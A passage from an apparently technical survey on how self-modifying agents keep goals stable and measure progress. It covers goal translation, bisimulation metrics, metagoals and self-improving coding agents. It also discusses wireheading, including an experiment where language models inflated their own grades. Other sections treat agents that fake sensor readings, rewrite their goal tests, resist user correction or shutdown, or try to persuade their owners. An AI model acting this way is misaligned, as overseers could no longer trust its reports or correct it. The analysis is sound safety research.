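A more detailed model can also raise questions that the old goal didn't answer. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but has two extra neutrons. If the old model treated both as carbon, the preimage includes both, just as the lifted loading bay includes every level of charge. *Ontology identification* argues that decisions like this depend on values, and compares this one to deciding how far chimpanzees count as persons. The preimage is a reasonable default, but the designer might have excluded some of the new states if the old model could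 have distinguished them.

Another approach is to define goals with variables that any good model will contain. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables. These could also be one agent before and after it rewrites its model. A hidden variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

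- Mediation: for anyone who knows the variable's value, the observations are independent of one another.
- Redundancy: each observation is enough by itself to determine the variable's value.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. You can work it out from any of several widely separated portions of the gas, and once you know the temperature, you can learn nothing more about one portion from the details of another.

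Wentworth and Lorell prove that an agent can always calculate a natural latent from the other model's hidden variable if that variable also meets the mediation condition. A variable that mediates between the observations must reflect anything they have in common, and this includes the natural latent because each observation determines it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that, under these assumptions, no other kind of variable has this guarantee.

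Suppose the floor robot has a gripper, and its goal is to hold an object until noon. If its camera and pressure sensor can each show whether it is holding the object, and their readings are otherwise unrelated, then "holding" is a natural latent. The robot could replace its model and still calculate "holding" from the new model's hidden variable, so its goal would still be defined.

The guarantee requires a natural latent, and many sets of observations have none, although approximate versions of the theorems cover variables that nearly meet the conditions. The old and new models must also agree about the relevant observations, but an agent often changes its model because the old one made bad predictions. Finally, the theorem establishes that a translation exists but does not provide a distance. The new model might represent temperature on a completely different scale, so the agent would still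 have to use the translation to convert its old distance.

Some translations are also simpler than others. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a linear ontology translation, in which a linear function recovers one ontology's features from another's. If the robot replaces its count of parcels with separate counts of red and blue parcels, it can recover the old count by adding the new ones. But if it replaces "holding" with "object between the fingers" and "gripper closed", no linear function can recover "holding", because it requires both at once.

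### Goals about sensor readings

A designer could avoid translation by defining the goal by sensor readings, which stay the same when the agent changes its internal model. de Blanc notes that AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, works this way because it maximizes the values it receives through a reward channel. The robot's goal could be that its range finder reads between 8 and 10 for both coordinates. The robot could then add a battery dimension, switch to a grid or adopt quantum physics without changing the goal.

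de Blanc rejects this approach because designers care about the environment, and a signal is only a proxy for it. The robot could meet its goal by putting boards in front of its range finder at the right distances. *Ontology identification* makes the same objection: an agent that wants to see pictures of diamonds could take control of its webcam instead of making any. Nor would the goal survive if the robot replaced its range finder with a different kind of sensor.

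Sensor readings are more useful for checking a translation. In de Blanc's method, they help match the two models, but the goal is still to stand at the end of the corridor. After a rewrite, the floor robot could drive to a few known positions and check that the old and new models place the same ones in the bay.

*Ontology identification* also suggests limiting the agent to models that describe causes. Its goal could then refer to whatever causes a picture of a diamond. The robot's goal could refer to the walls that normally cause its range readings, so boards in front of the sensor wouldn't count. But this requires the agent to identify the right cause in each new model, which is again a translation problem.

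### Distances based on behaviour

The distance in the battery example failed because it compared coordinates. A bisimulation metric instead compares what happens after each state. It applies to a Markov decision process, which gives the reward and next-state probabilities for every action in every state. Two states are bisimilar if each action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states.

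*Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012) points out that this definition requires the probabilities to match exactly, so a tiny difference is enough to make two states count as different. A metric can measure how different they are. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) bases its distances on the Kantorovich metric, which is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. A common version is

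d(s, t) = max over actions a of [ |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ K(p(s, a), p(t, a)) ]

Here r is the reward, p is the distribution of next states, γ is the discount factor, and K is the Kantorovich distance, which uses d itself to measure how far the probability moves. The agent can start with d = 0 everywhere and apply the formula repeatedly until the values settle. Bisimilar states end up at distance zero, so d is a pseudometric rather than a metric. The distance is the same whether the robot records charge in per cent or as a fraction, because the choice doesn't affect the rewards or the probabilities.

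The standard version can fail to measure progress at all. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for each second in the bay, stays there once it arrives, and has γ = 0.9. Because the formula takes the maximum over actions, it includes the case where the robot always drives away. Every position outside the bay is therefore at distance 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 from the positions inside it, whether the robot is 1 metre away or 8.

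Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, defines a version that considers only the actions a particular policy takes. If the policy drives the robot straight to the bay at 1 metre per second, the distance from the bay falls as the robot approaches, from about 3.44 at (4, 9) to 2.71 at (5, 9), 1.9 at (6, 9) and 1 at (7, 9).

This version also handles the battery sensibly. If the goal allows any charge, a robot at (4, 9) with 20 per cent is at distance zero from one with 10 per cent, since both can drive the 4 metres. A robot there with 5 per cent stops halfway and never gets a reward, so it is at distance 6.56 from the other two.

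The result still depends on how the designer writes the reward. If the robot gets a reward of 1 on arrival and nothing afterwards, its distance from the bay is 0.73 at (4, 9) and rises to 1 at (7, 9). A state far from the bay then resembles one in which the robot has already finished, because neither leads to a reward soon. Bisimulation metrics measure how similarly two states behave, so they match progress only with some rewards.

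They also take a lot of computation. Castro explains that earlier methods needed a table of all the states, which made them impractical for large problems. His two approximations work in worlds where actions have predictable results. One uses sampling, and the other trains a network that can also handle continuous states.

An agent can't translate its goal into the new model with a bisimulation metric alone, because it needs to know the new model's rewards to calculate distances there. If it knows those rewards, it can compare the two models directly. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, define a distance between the states of two processes and prove that it is symmetric and obeys a triangle inequality across processes.

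Tao and colleagues use this to analyse how well a policy transfers from one process to another, not to study self-modification. The triangle inequality would still be useful to an agent that rewrites its model many times. If a state in its first model is 0.3 from the matching state in its second, and that state is 0.2 from its match in the third, the first and third states are at most 0.5 apart. The agent could therefore bound the total drift in the meaning of its states by adding up the changes, without keeping every old model.

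### A new distance for each framework

An agent could use a separate distance for each representation instead of carrying one distance through every change. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a theoretical system that does this as it repeatedly builds new frameworks for its own reasoning. Each framework n has a language, a set of axioms, a space Xₙ of possible states of knowledge, and a distance dₙ between those states. A state of knowledge records which statements the system has settled.

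Within a framework, each step of reasoning multiplies the distance between any two states by at most c, where c is below 1, and the system approaches a set of stable states Λₙ. When its distance to this set falls below a threshold ε, the system has nearly exhausted the framework and builds a new one. If it starts at distance 4 and c is 0.5, it gets below ε = 0.1 within 6 steps. The distance to Λₙ has the same form as the robot's distance to the bay, but here the system changes its representation when the distance is small.

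Hegelich and colleagues also say that each purpose, which they sometimes call a teleological dimension, makes certain signals meaningful. When the system adopts a new purpose, it keeps the past experience that is still meaningful under that purpose and can start using signals it used to exclude. For example, if the floor robot adopts the purpose of saving energy, its old speed records become evidence about battery use, and it can start using battery readings it used to ignore.

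This also makes sense for an agent that adds an ordinary dimension, because it could use old records to learn how the new variable behaves, provided it kept the readings. Hegelich and colleagues want the system to store its memories together with the framework in which they arose, because the same record may mean something different in a later framework.

One of their rules seems too strict. The system excludes any signal that is meaningful under a purpose it has rejected, even if it needs that signal for a purpose it is pursuing. A robot that had rejected the purpose of tracking people would have to ignore its camera if the images could be used for tracking, even though it might need them to find the bay.

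Hegelich and colleagues report no experiments and give no rule for relating dₙ to dₙ₊₁. Each new framework comes with a translation of the old language, so the system could use the old distance to compare new states by their verdicts on the old statements. But the old distance covers only statements that the old framework could prove or disprove, and the new framework is built to settle a statement that the old one could not. The system would have to leave that statement out, so the result would be a pseudometric that ignores what the new framework added.

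## May the agent change its own goal or measure of progress?

An agent that translates its goal into a new model is trying to preserve the goal, but it could use the same ability to make the goal easier. The floor robot at (4, 9) is 4 metres from the loading bay, and it could reduce this distance to zero without moving, either by expanding the goal region G to cover the whole floor or by setting the distance d to zero for every pair of states, which would still make d a pseudometric. If its program accepted only true metrics, the robot could divide every distance by 1,000 and reduce its measured distance from the goal to 0.004.

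A ban on all such edits would also rule out some the agent needs. When the robot discovers the wall, it should replace straight-line distance with the length of the drive, which raises the figure from 4 to 15.7. When it learns to climb the wall, the figure should fall again. The direction of the change therefore doesn't show whether the robot has corrected its measure or cheated.

### A language model that grades itself

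In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) tested what happens when a system controls the measure it is trained to maximize. They trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to summarize news articles, do single-digit arithmetic and judge whether film reviews were positive. In one condition, the model answered and then graded its answer between 0 and 1, and the grade was its reward. In another, the model also graded itself, but the reward came from an external check. In a third, the reward came from the external check and the model gave no grade.

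When Llama's own grade was the reward, its reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an external reward and no self-grading, both were about 0.20. When Llama graded itself but the grades didn't count as reward, they still exceeded accuracy on summaries by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when they did count. An agent can therefore greatly overestimate its own progress out of overconfidence, even when it has no incentive to cheat.

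Africa and Ting also prove that cheating is the best policy if the agent can always cheat to earn the maximum reward of 1, while honest work earns at most r per step, with r below 1. Cheating at every step earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and no policy can earn more. One honest step followed by cheating forever earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ), which is lower by 1 − r. This difference doesn't depend on γ, so making the agent more patient wouldn't make the honest step worthwhile.

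The models were small, and they could cheat just by writing a high number. An agent that had to find and rewrite its own distance function would have a harder job. An agent can also cheat and still do the work. Mistral inflated its grades for arithmetic but still got about 75 per cent of the answers right.

### What the goal is about

Whether an edit counts as success depends on what the goal refers to. In *Locality of goals*, adamShimi uses a classification by Evan Hubinger, in which a goal can depend on four things. For the floor robot, they could be:

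- the environment: the robot is in the bay;
- its input: the range finder reads between 8 and 10 for both coordinates;
- its output: the robot sends the command to turn left;
- its internal state: the number stored as "distance to goal" is zero.

A robot with the last goal would achieve it by overwriting the number. Overwriting the number wouldn't help a robot with the first goal, because the bay would be as far away as before.

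adamShimi's measure of locality is inversely proportional to how far from the agent one must look to check the goal. If the robot at (4, 9) wants a parcel to be at the centre of the bay, (9, 9), one must look 5 metres away. To check the stored number, it is enough to look inside the robot. The more local a goal is, the easier it is for the agent to achieve it by tampering with itself.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's thermostat example shows how a goal can become less local. A simple thermostat could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different equipment, so its goal concerns only the state of its sensor. If it also had a camera, a location signal and some ability to reason about them, it would be much harder to use for anything except heating its room, and it would make more sense to say its goal is about heat.

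One commenter objected that the radius depends on circumstances, since a goal of keeping a room above 23 °C isn't very local if someone moves the room across the continent. The same commenter doubted that goals about the environment exist, because an agent can check only its inputs, outputs and internal state. The robot's evidence is limited in this way, but two robots with the same evidence can still plan differently. A robot with a goal about its position on the floor will predict that putting boards in front of its range finder leaves it outside the bay, while a robot with a goal about readings will count the boards as a solution.

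A goal can be a region of the state space without being about the world. In Ikon Flux, for example, the goal of the hunger drive is a lower stored intensity, so a machine that could edit the intensity directly could meet that goal without eating. This is a good reason to protect Loki's drives from change, as Nivel and Thórisson did.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines agents that can tamper with their inputs. A "delusion box" sits between the world and the agent's sensors and runs any program the agent gives it, so the agent can leave its observations unchanged or replace them with any others.

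"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes four idealized agents, which seek rewards, a goal, correct predictions and knowledge. Each has a box that lets it change its own observations. The reward-seeking agent programs the box to show a reward of 1 forever, and the prediction-seeking agent programs it to produce an easily predicted sequence. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids using the box constantly, because it can't learn about the outside world from observations it has written itself.

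The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations satisfy the goal, halved for each step it has to wait. Suppose the box could produce a convincing observation of the bay in one step, and driving there takes four. If p is the agent's probability that the box exists, using the box is worth at least p/2 and driving is worth at most 1/16, so the agent will cheat by using the box once p is above 1/8. The agent needs less evidence that the box exists when the goal is harder to reach honestly. If the wall makes the drive 16 steps long, p only has to be above 1/32,768.

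This is a strong argument against goals that refer to observations, such as the one Ring and Orseau give their goal-seeking agent. It doesn't directly apply to a goal about positions on the floor. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard replies with examples of agents that calculate utility from a model of the world and do not choose to delude themselves. Such an agent would expect that using the box would change its observations but not its position. It could still go wrong if it edited the model or the utility function.

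### Three ways to judge a change of goal

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an agent with a goal will try to keep it, because the goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future versions also pursue it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when this argument holds. In the paper's model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the utility function or policy it will use from the next step onwards. The agent can make any change at any time.

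An agent that can modify itself may judge the future in one of three ways. A hedonistic agent uses the utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent judges by its current utility function but assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions, whatever it edits. A realistic agent also judges by its current utility function, but it predicts how the edited agent will behave.

Suppose no wall blocks the floor robot, it gets a utility of 1 for each second in the bay, and γ = 0.9. Driving there takes 4 seconds, so keeping its goal is worth 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.56. The robot could instead change its utility function to give 1 everywhere. It would then have no reason to drive, and we assume it would stop where it is.

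| Agent | Utility function it judges by | Policy it expects to follow | Value of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | New | Either | 10 |
| Ignorant | Current | Current | 6.56 |
| Realistic | Current | New | 0 |

The hedonistic robot makes the edit, the realistic robot refuses, and the ignorant robot is indifferent, so it might make the edit by accident. In the paper's example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it set its utility to 1 forever. A hedonistic program would use the bug and stop caring about chess. A realistic program would not use it, because it would foresee winning fewer games.

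The realistic agent's rule can also tell a correction to the distance from a cheat, if the distance is only a tool for choosing actions and G stays fixed as the standard. With the wall in place, a robot that follows straight-line distance gets stuck, which is worth 0. Changing the distance to the length of the drive gets the robot to the bay in about 15.7 seconds, which is worth about 1.9. Setting every distance to zero gives it no reason to move, so that edit is also worth 0. The robot should therefore accept the first edit, although it raises the distance from 4 to 15.7, and reject the second, which lowers it to 0.

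Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. The proof goes one step at a time. If the agent is acting optimally now, it won't adopt a policy that would do worse after some possible observation, because keeping the old policy would have a higher expected value. The agent may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but only if the change doesn't make its actions worse by the original utility function.

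The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The agent knows what each edit will do to its later behaviour.
- Its observations depend on what it does in the world, and not on the edit itself. A new program that drained the robot's battery faster would break this assumption.
- The set of possible observations stays the same. A robot that adds a battery sensor has a new set, and its old utility function may not apply there.
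- The agent takes only the actions its policy chooses. The new policy could behave badly after other actions, such as one caused by a motor fault.

The most restrictive assumption is that the first policy is optimal. An agent that already acts optimally doesn't need a better distance function, so the guarantee covers the agents with the least to gain from rewriting themselves. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that the guarantee fails for agents with limited rationality. Misalignment may grow exponentially in an agent that sometimes chooses a suboptimal action, but it doesn't grow over time in one that has slightly wrong values, has an inaccurate model of the world or discounts the future wrongly. For example, if an error in the position of the bay started at 1 centimetre and doubled with each rewrite, after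 ten rewrites it would be over 10 metres, wider than the whole floor.

### Metagoals

Everitt and colleagues aim for a goal that never changes. Goertzel (2024) argues in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* that this is unrealistic and not always desirable for very capable systems. He rejects making part of the system immutable, since the adaptive parts would often find ways around it. The system could also ask, bribe or negotiate with people or other AI systems to change the part it can't change itself. Copying a set of human goals into the machine wouldn't work well either, because those goals are ambiguous and keep evolving.

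His alternative is a metagoal, which is a goal about how the system's other goals may change. The system spends most of its effort on its ordinary goals G and some of it on keeping each change to G smaller than the last:

d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t − N))

Here N is the time between checks, c is a number below 1, and d is now the distance between two goals instead of two states. For loading bays of the same size and orientation, d could be how far one would have to slide to cover the other. If the robot moves its bay by 10 centimetres and c is 0.9, its next change must be under 9 centimetres and the one after that under 8.1.

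Goertzel then allows more of the system to change:

| Goal | Metagoal | Metric | Rule for each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Fixed | Fixed | Smaller than the last by the factor c |
| Changes | Changes | Fixed | The same rule, for goal and metagoal |
| Changes | Changes | Changes | The same rule, for all three |
| Changes | Changes | Changes | No larger than a fixed limit for each |

The versions with a factor c rely on the contraction mapping theorem. A function F from a complete metric space to itself is a contraction if it shrinks the distance between any two points to at most a fixed fraction c of what it was, so that d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y) with c below 1. By the theorem, F leaves exactly one point unchanged, and applying F repeatedly from any starting point converges to that point. Goertzel takes x to be a probability distribution over the whole system's states, including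 its memory and goals, and F to be the effect of letting the system run for a while. He argues that the metagoal makes F a contraction on average, so the system should settle into a stable pattern.

He describes his proofs as rough sketches, and this step has a gap. The metagoal compares successive changes in one system, while a contraction has to bring two different systems closer together. Suppose one robot's bay has its left edge at x = 8 and another's at x = 0. Each robot moves its bay towards the other's by 0.1 metres, then 0.05, then 0.025 and so on. Both obey the metagoal and their goals settle down, but the bays' left edges end up 7.6 metres apart. A contraction would require both robots to settle on the same goal.

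Letting the metagoal change creates another difficulty. Suppose the robot loosens its own factor from 0.9 to 0.95, then to 0.975, halving the gap to 1 each time. Each change to the metagoal is half the size of the last, which easily satisfies the rule. But the changes to the goal continue forever, with their size levelling off at about 81 per cent of the first. Goertzel prevents this by keeping the factor c fixed, but then at least one part of the metagoal can't change.

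In the last version, Goertzel replaces the contraction theorem with Schauder's theorem, which applies to a continuous function from a compact, convex set to itself. Compactness roughly means that every system in the set is close to one of a finite number of template systems, and convexity means that mixtures of allowed systems are also allowed. Schauder's theorem guarantees that the function leaves some point unchanged, but not that the system will reach that point. For example, repeatedly turning a disc by 90 degrees leaves its centre in place but never moves any other point there. Goertzel relies on the system to search for an unchanged point, perhaps by simulating many versions of itself, and acknowledges that this suits machines with far more computing power than early ones are likely to have.

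### How far a goal can drift

The shrinking rule does give one firm guarantee. If the first change has size s and each later change is at most c times the one before, the total drift is at most

s + cs + c²s + … = s / (1 − c)

This follows from the triangle inequality and needs no contraction theorem. For a first change of 0.1 metres:

| c | Largest possible drift |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 m |
| 0.9 | 1 m |
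| 0.99 | 10 m |

The bay is 2 metres wide. With c = 0.9, the final bay still covers at least half the original if it moves along one axis. With c = 0.99, the limit on its movement is as wide as the room, so the bay could end up almost anywhere on the floor and the rule hardly protects the original goal. A designer who measures c therefore has to do it very accurately.

Keeping each change small does not limit the total change in this way. If the robot may move its bay by 0.1 metres each time, 20 changes can take the bay completely outside its original area. The fixed limits in Goertzel's last version also allow this. Even changes that shrink towards zero can add up without limit if they shrink too slowly, as 0.1, 0.1/2, 0.1/3 and so on do.

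Random disturbances bring this problem back. Goertzel expects them to keep the goal trembling slightly, like a damped oscillator in a noisy environment. But an oscillator's spring pulls it back to its resting point, whereas the metagoal only resists movement, like friction. If each change moved the bay 0.1 metres left or right at random, the bay would typically be about 2 metres from its original position after 400 changes. A rule that keeps G within 1 metre of the original bay would prevent this, but the system would need a permanent record of the original and a way to measure distance from it.

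Goertzel also lists ways the argument could fail. The metagoal may have too little influence, rare events may cause large jumps, or later rewrites may gradually bypass it. The metric may also leave out something important. Suppose the robot's goal is to deliver a certain number of parcels a day, and the distance between targets m and n is |2⁻ᵐ − 2⁻ⁿ|. As the target rises from 1 to 2, 3 and 4, the measured changes are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. The changes keep halving even if the target rises forever. The contraction theorem excludes this case because it requires a complete space, in which every sequence whose members get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit, and no finite number of parcels is the limit of this sequence.

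### The unchanging super-metric

If the metric changes, "smaller than the last change" may mean something different at each step. Goertzel uses the current metric to evaluate its replacement, which is possible if goals and metrics are programs and the metric can compare programs. To analyse the result, he introduces a fixed "super-metric" D, which measures distances between triples of goal, metagoal and metric. If the distance under D between successive triples shrinks by a factor c at each step, the triples converge to a final triple, provided the space is complete.

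He suggests that applying the system's own rule with its current metric will satisfy this condition on D. That requires the two measures to agree closely. If they can differ by a factor of up to 2 in either direction, a change that is 0.9 times as large as the last one under the current metric could be up to 3.6 times as large under D. For c = 0.9, the argument is safe only if the two measures always agree to within about 5 per cent.

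A fixed super-metric D also looks like the immutable part that Goertzel rejects. He answers that D is only a tool for analysing the system, which never uses it, so there is nothing inside the system to work around. This avoids the contradiction, but D then doesn't restrain the system. Someone outside would have to use D to check the system's changes, or show in advance that the system's own metrics will stay close to it.

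New dimensions are also a problem for the theorem, because it concerns a function from one space to itself. When the robot adds battery charge as a dimension, its goals become regions of a different space. Goertzel's larger space of programs could contain both the old goal and the new one, but the distance between them would have to depend on what the programs do rather than how many characters differ.

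Goertzel would sometimes relax these restraints. Under one of his hybrid metagoals, a system that has done very badly at its ordinary goals for a long time favours changing its goals, metagoals and metrics, even if the conditions for gradual change don't fully hold. This could free a system from a goal that has become impossible. But it would also let a robot stuck behind the wall change its goal from the loading bay to a place on its own side, when that is the easiest way to succeed.

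### A goal that only the user can edit

In Swan and colleagues' architecture, by contrast, the user can change the goals G at any time, while the agent can change only its model M. Africa and Ting's results support keeping the standard outside the agent's control, since reward continued to track accuracy when the reward came from outside the agent.

But the arrangement may give the agent a reason to interfere with the user. Suppose the user is about to move the bay to the opposite corner. A realistic robot judges the move by its current goal, so it values allowing the move at 0 and preventing it at 6.56. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their realistic agent would resist designers who wanted to correct a badly specified utility function. Arbital's *Convergent strategies of self-modification* makes the same point about an agent that wants only to make paperclips and has a shutdown procedure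 in its code. By default, the agent won't want the procedure to run, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

q\*, the planning formula in Swan and colleagues' book, partly avoids this. It assumes that every later action will also serve the current G, which is how an ignorant agent plans. The robot therefore sees no advantage in stopping the user from changing G. It also sees no harm in an accidental change to G, so the designer would have to prevent such changes some other way. The robot's indifference could disappear if M came to include the user's plans and how the robot would act under a new goal.

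A rule that the agent can't edit G is also hard to enforce when the agent is part of the world it acts on. In Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), the environment, which includes the programmers, holds the agent's code. The agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program runs. A user can therefore reject a rewrite, and the utility function that defines a good agent doesn't have to be stored inside the agent. The robot's owner could keep G on another computer and use it to judge each new program. But the robot might learn to reach that computer, since both are in the same world.

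Goertzel's warning about bribery and negotiation applies here, since the robot could try to persuade its owner to choose an easier bay. The risk depends on how the robot judges changes. A hedonistic robot would gain from an easier goal, but a realistic one would have no reason to ask for an easier goal unless the change also served its current one.

Protecting the text of G isn't enough if the agent can change what the text refers to. G requires both coordinates to be between 8 and 10, so the robot at (4, 9) could pass the goal test without moving by adding 4 to every x-coordinate it calculates. It would then read its position as (8, 9). The user would also have to protect the link between coordinates and places on the floor, or check that link at known positions after each rewrite.

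## How systems that rewrite themselves measure progress

A system that edits its own program needs a rule for deciding which edits to keep. The best-known designs evaluate whole programs using a proof, a list of solved tasks or a test score, rather than a distance between states of the world.

### Proving that a rewrite will help

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a machine that may rewrite any part of its code, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. One part of its initial program acts in the world and another searches for proofs. The searcher works from axioms about the hardware, the initial program, the environment and a utility function u, which is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. It looks for a new program together with a proof that

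u(switching to the new program now) > u(leaving the current program in place)

When it finds both, the machine runs the new program, which can even replace the proof searcher.

An agent that keeps its current program can continue to look for other rewrites. Suppose the floor robot finds a program that makes every trip a second shorter but deletes the proof searcher to save memory. Before switching, the robot must prove that the shorter trips are worth more than all the later improvements it would give up. This is why Schmidhuber calls any rewrite that passes the test globally optimal, if the axioms are consistent.

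Before Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself, it has to prove that rewriting now is worth more than continuing to search for proofs, but not how much either option is worth. For example, a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher may be easy to justify even if the machine can't calculate the exact benefit. The machine can also change its utility function, but only if it proves that the change is better by the old one. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent also judges changes of goal by its current utility function.

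Requiring proof makes the design hard to use. Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine may have to ignore some good rewrites, and it has limited time to prove the rest. Nivel and colleagues noted in 2013 that the Gödel machine had still not been implemented. They judged an improvement by its observed effect on performance rather than by proof, and later systems have mostly done the same.

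### Adding to a list of solved tasks

Schmidhuber's later framework, which he set out in *POWERPLAY* (2011), invents its own tasks. At each step it searches for a new task and a modified problem solver that meet three conditions:

- The old solver cannot solve the new task.
- The new solver can.
- The new solver can still solve every earlier task on the list.

Solvers can be ordered by inclusion, where one ranks above another if it can do everything the other can and something more. This ordering is only partial, because some solvers can't be ranked against each other. For example, if one version of a floor robot can reach only the loading bay and another can reach only the charger, neither ranks above the other.

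The list protects only the abilities the system has recorded. A solver can often do things that nobody has tested, and a modification may destroy those abilities without breaking any of the conditions. The length of the list is also a poor measure of progress, because the system could keep adding trivial tasks. Schmidhuber expects this to stop when the solver runs out of storage and has to reuse code across tasks.

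A second version of POWERPLAY gives each solver s a cost:

Cost(s) = L(s) + α Σ [ t(T) − r(T) ]

L(s) is the length of the solver, t(T) is the time it takes on task T, r(T) is the reward for solving T, and α sets how much time counts compared with length. The system accepts a new solver if it lowers the cost over all tasks so far by more than a fixed amount ε. Suppose α is 1, and a new version of the robot's program reaches the bay in 10 seconds instead of 30, reaches the charger in 25 seconds instead of 20, and is 5 bits longer. The rewards stay the same, so the cost falls by 20 − 5 − 5 = 10. The second version of POWERPLAY could accept this program, but the first would reject it if the list required reaching the charger within 20 seconds.

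In *First Experiments with POWERPLAY*, Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012) ran the framework on a recurrent neural network, which kept adding tasks and often reused code from earlier ones. It is less certain whether this helps with tasks that people set, and Schmidhuber warns that self-invented tasks may even slow the search for solutions to some of those.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

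Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proofs with tests. Their system (DGM) starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The model itself never changes. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few children.
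2. The parent examines logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The resulting child attempts a set of coding tasks, starting with 10. The most promising agents go on to attempt more.
4. The child joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, where agents fix problems in existing Python projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had learned, for example, to replace a particular string in a file instead of rewriting it all, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. When Zhang and colleagues switched to a newer model, the original agent scored 19.0 per cent on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5, so the gains weren't specific to one model.

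Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. When the original agent made all the edits, scores rose at first but soon levelled off. When they removed the archive and always edited the latest version, the system made very little progress on SWE-bench, because a bad edit made later improvements harder.

The archive helps because reaching a better agent can require going through worse ones, just as the floor robot has to drive away from the bay to get round the wall. The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent included two drops in score, and a rule that kept only immediate improvements would have ended that lineage at the first drop.

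Each task in the coding benchmark has a goal region, the set of versions of the code that pass the task's tests. The benchmark reports the share of tasks that the agent passes. An attempt that fails because of one wrong character counts the same as an empty file, so the score doesn't measure how far a failed attempt is from the goal region.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

DGM relies on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself. This is plausible, since self-improvement here is a coding task, but Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that it holds only weakly. They compared each agent's own score with the best score among its descendants in finished searches by DGM and SICA, a similar system without DGM's open-ended exploration.

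Their own system, HGM, uses a measure they call clade-metaproductivity. A clade is an agent together with all its descendants, and its metaproductivity is the score that its best member can be expected to reach by the end of the search. HGM estimates this by pooling the results of every agent in the clade:

estimate = successes in the clade / (successes + failures in the clade)

Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tasks and its two children pass 5 and 4. Agent B passes only 4, but its children pass 7 and 8. A's estimate is 15/30, or 50 per cent, and B's is 19/30, or about 63 per cent, so HGM is more likely to build on B.

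The table gives the correlation between each system's measure and the best score among an agent's descendants. A value of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. In the weighted figures, estimates based on more tests count more.

| System and measure | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA, own score | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
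| DGM, own score | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| HGM, pooled clade score | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

For HGM, the researchers left out the branch containing the best descendant, because otherwise the estimate would have included part of the answer. The pooled score still did better in every column, though its lead on SWE-bench was small without the weighting. Each row comes from a different search, so the differences may partly reflect the agents each system happened to produce.

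HGM's final agent passed 56.7 per cent of 60 SWE-bench tasks, up from 40 per cent at the start. DGM reached 53.3 per cent and SICA 50.0. The gap between HGM and DGM is only two tasks. The difference in computing time is more convincing, with HGM using 517 CPU-hours and DGM 1,231. Scores from separate studies are hard to compare because the underlying models differ. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), for example, cites a newer system that reached 78.3 per cent on the same 60 tasks with another model.

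An agent's own score is rather like the robot's straight-line distance to the bay, because it measures only the present position. Clade-metaproductivity is closer to cost-to-go. Wang, Piękos and colleagues prove that a system that knew its clade-metaproductivity exactly could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine, provided that only the final agent's score matters, tests are repeatable, proofs use none of the budget and every edit uses one unit of it. But knowing it exactly, like knowing the exact cost-to-go, would require already knowing how well the search could turn out. For an agent without children, HGM's estimate of clade-metaproductivity is the agent's own score.

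### Changing the evaluator during the search

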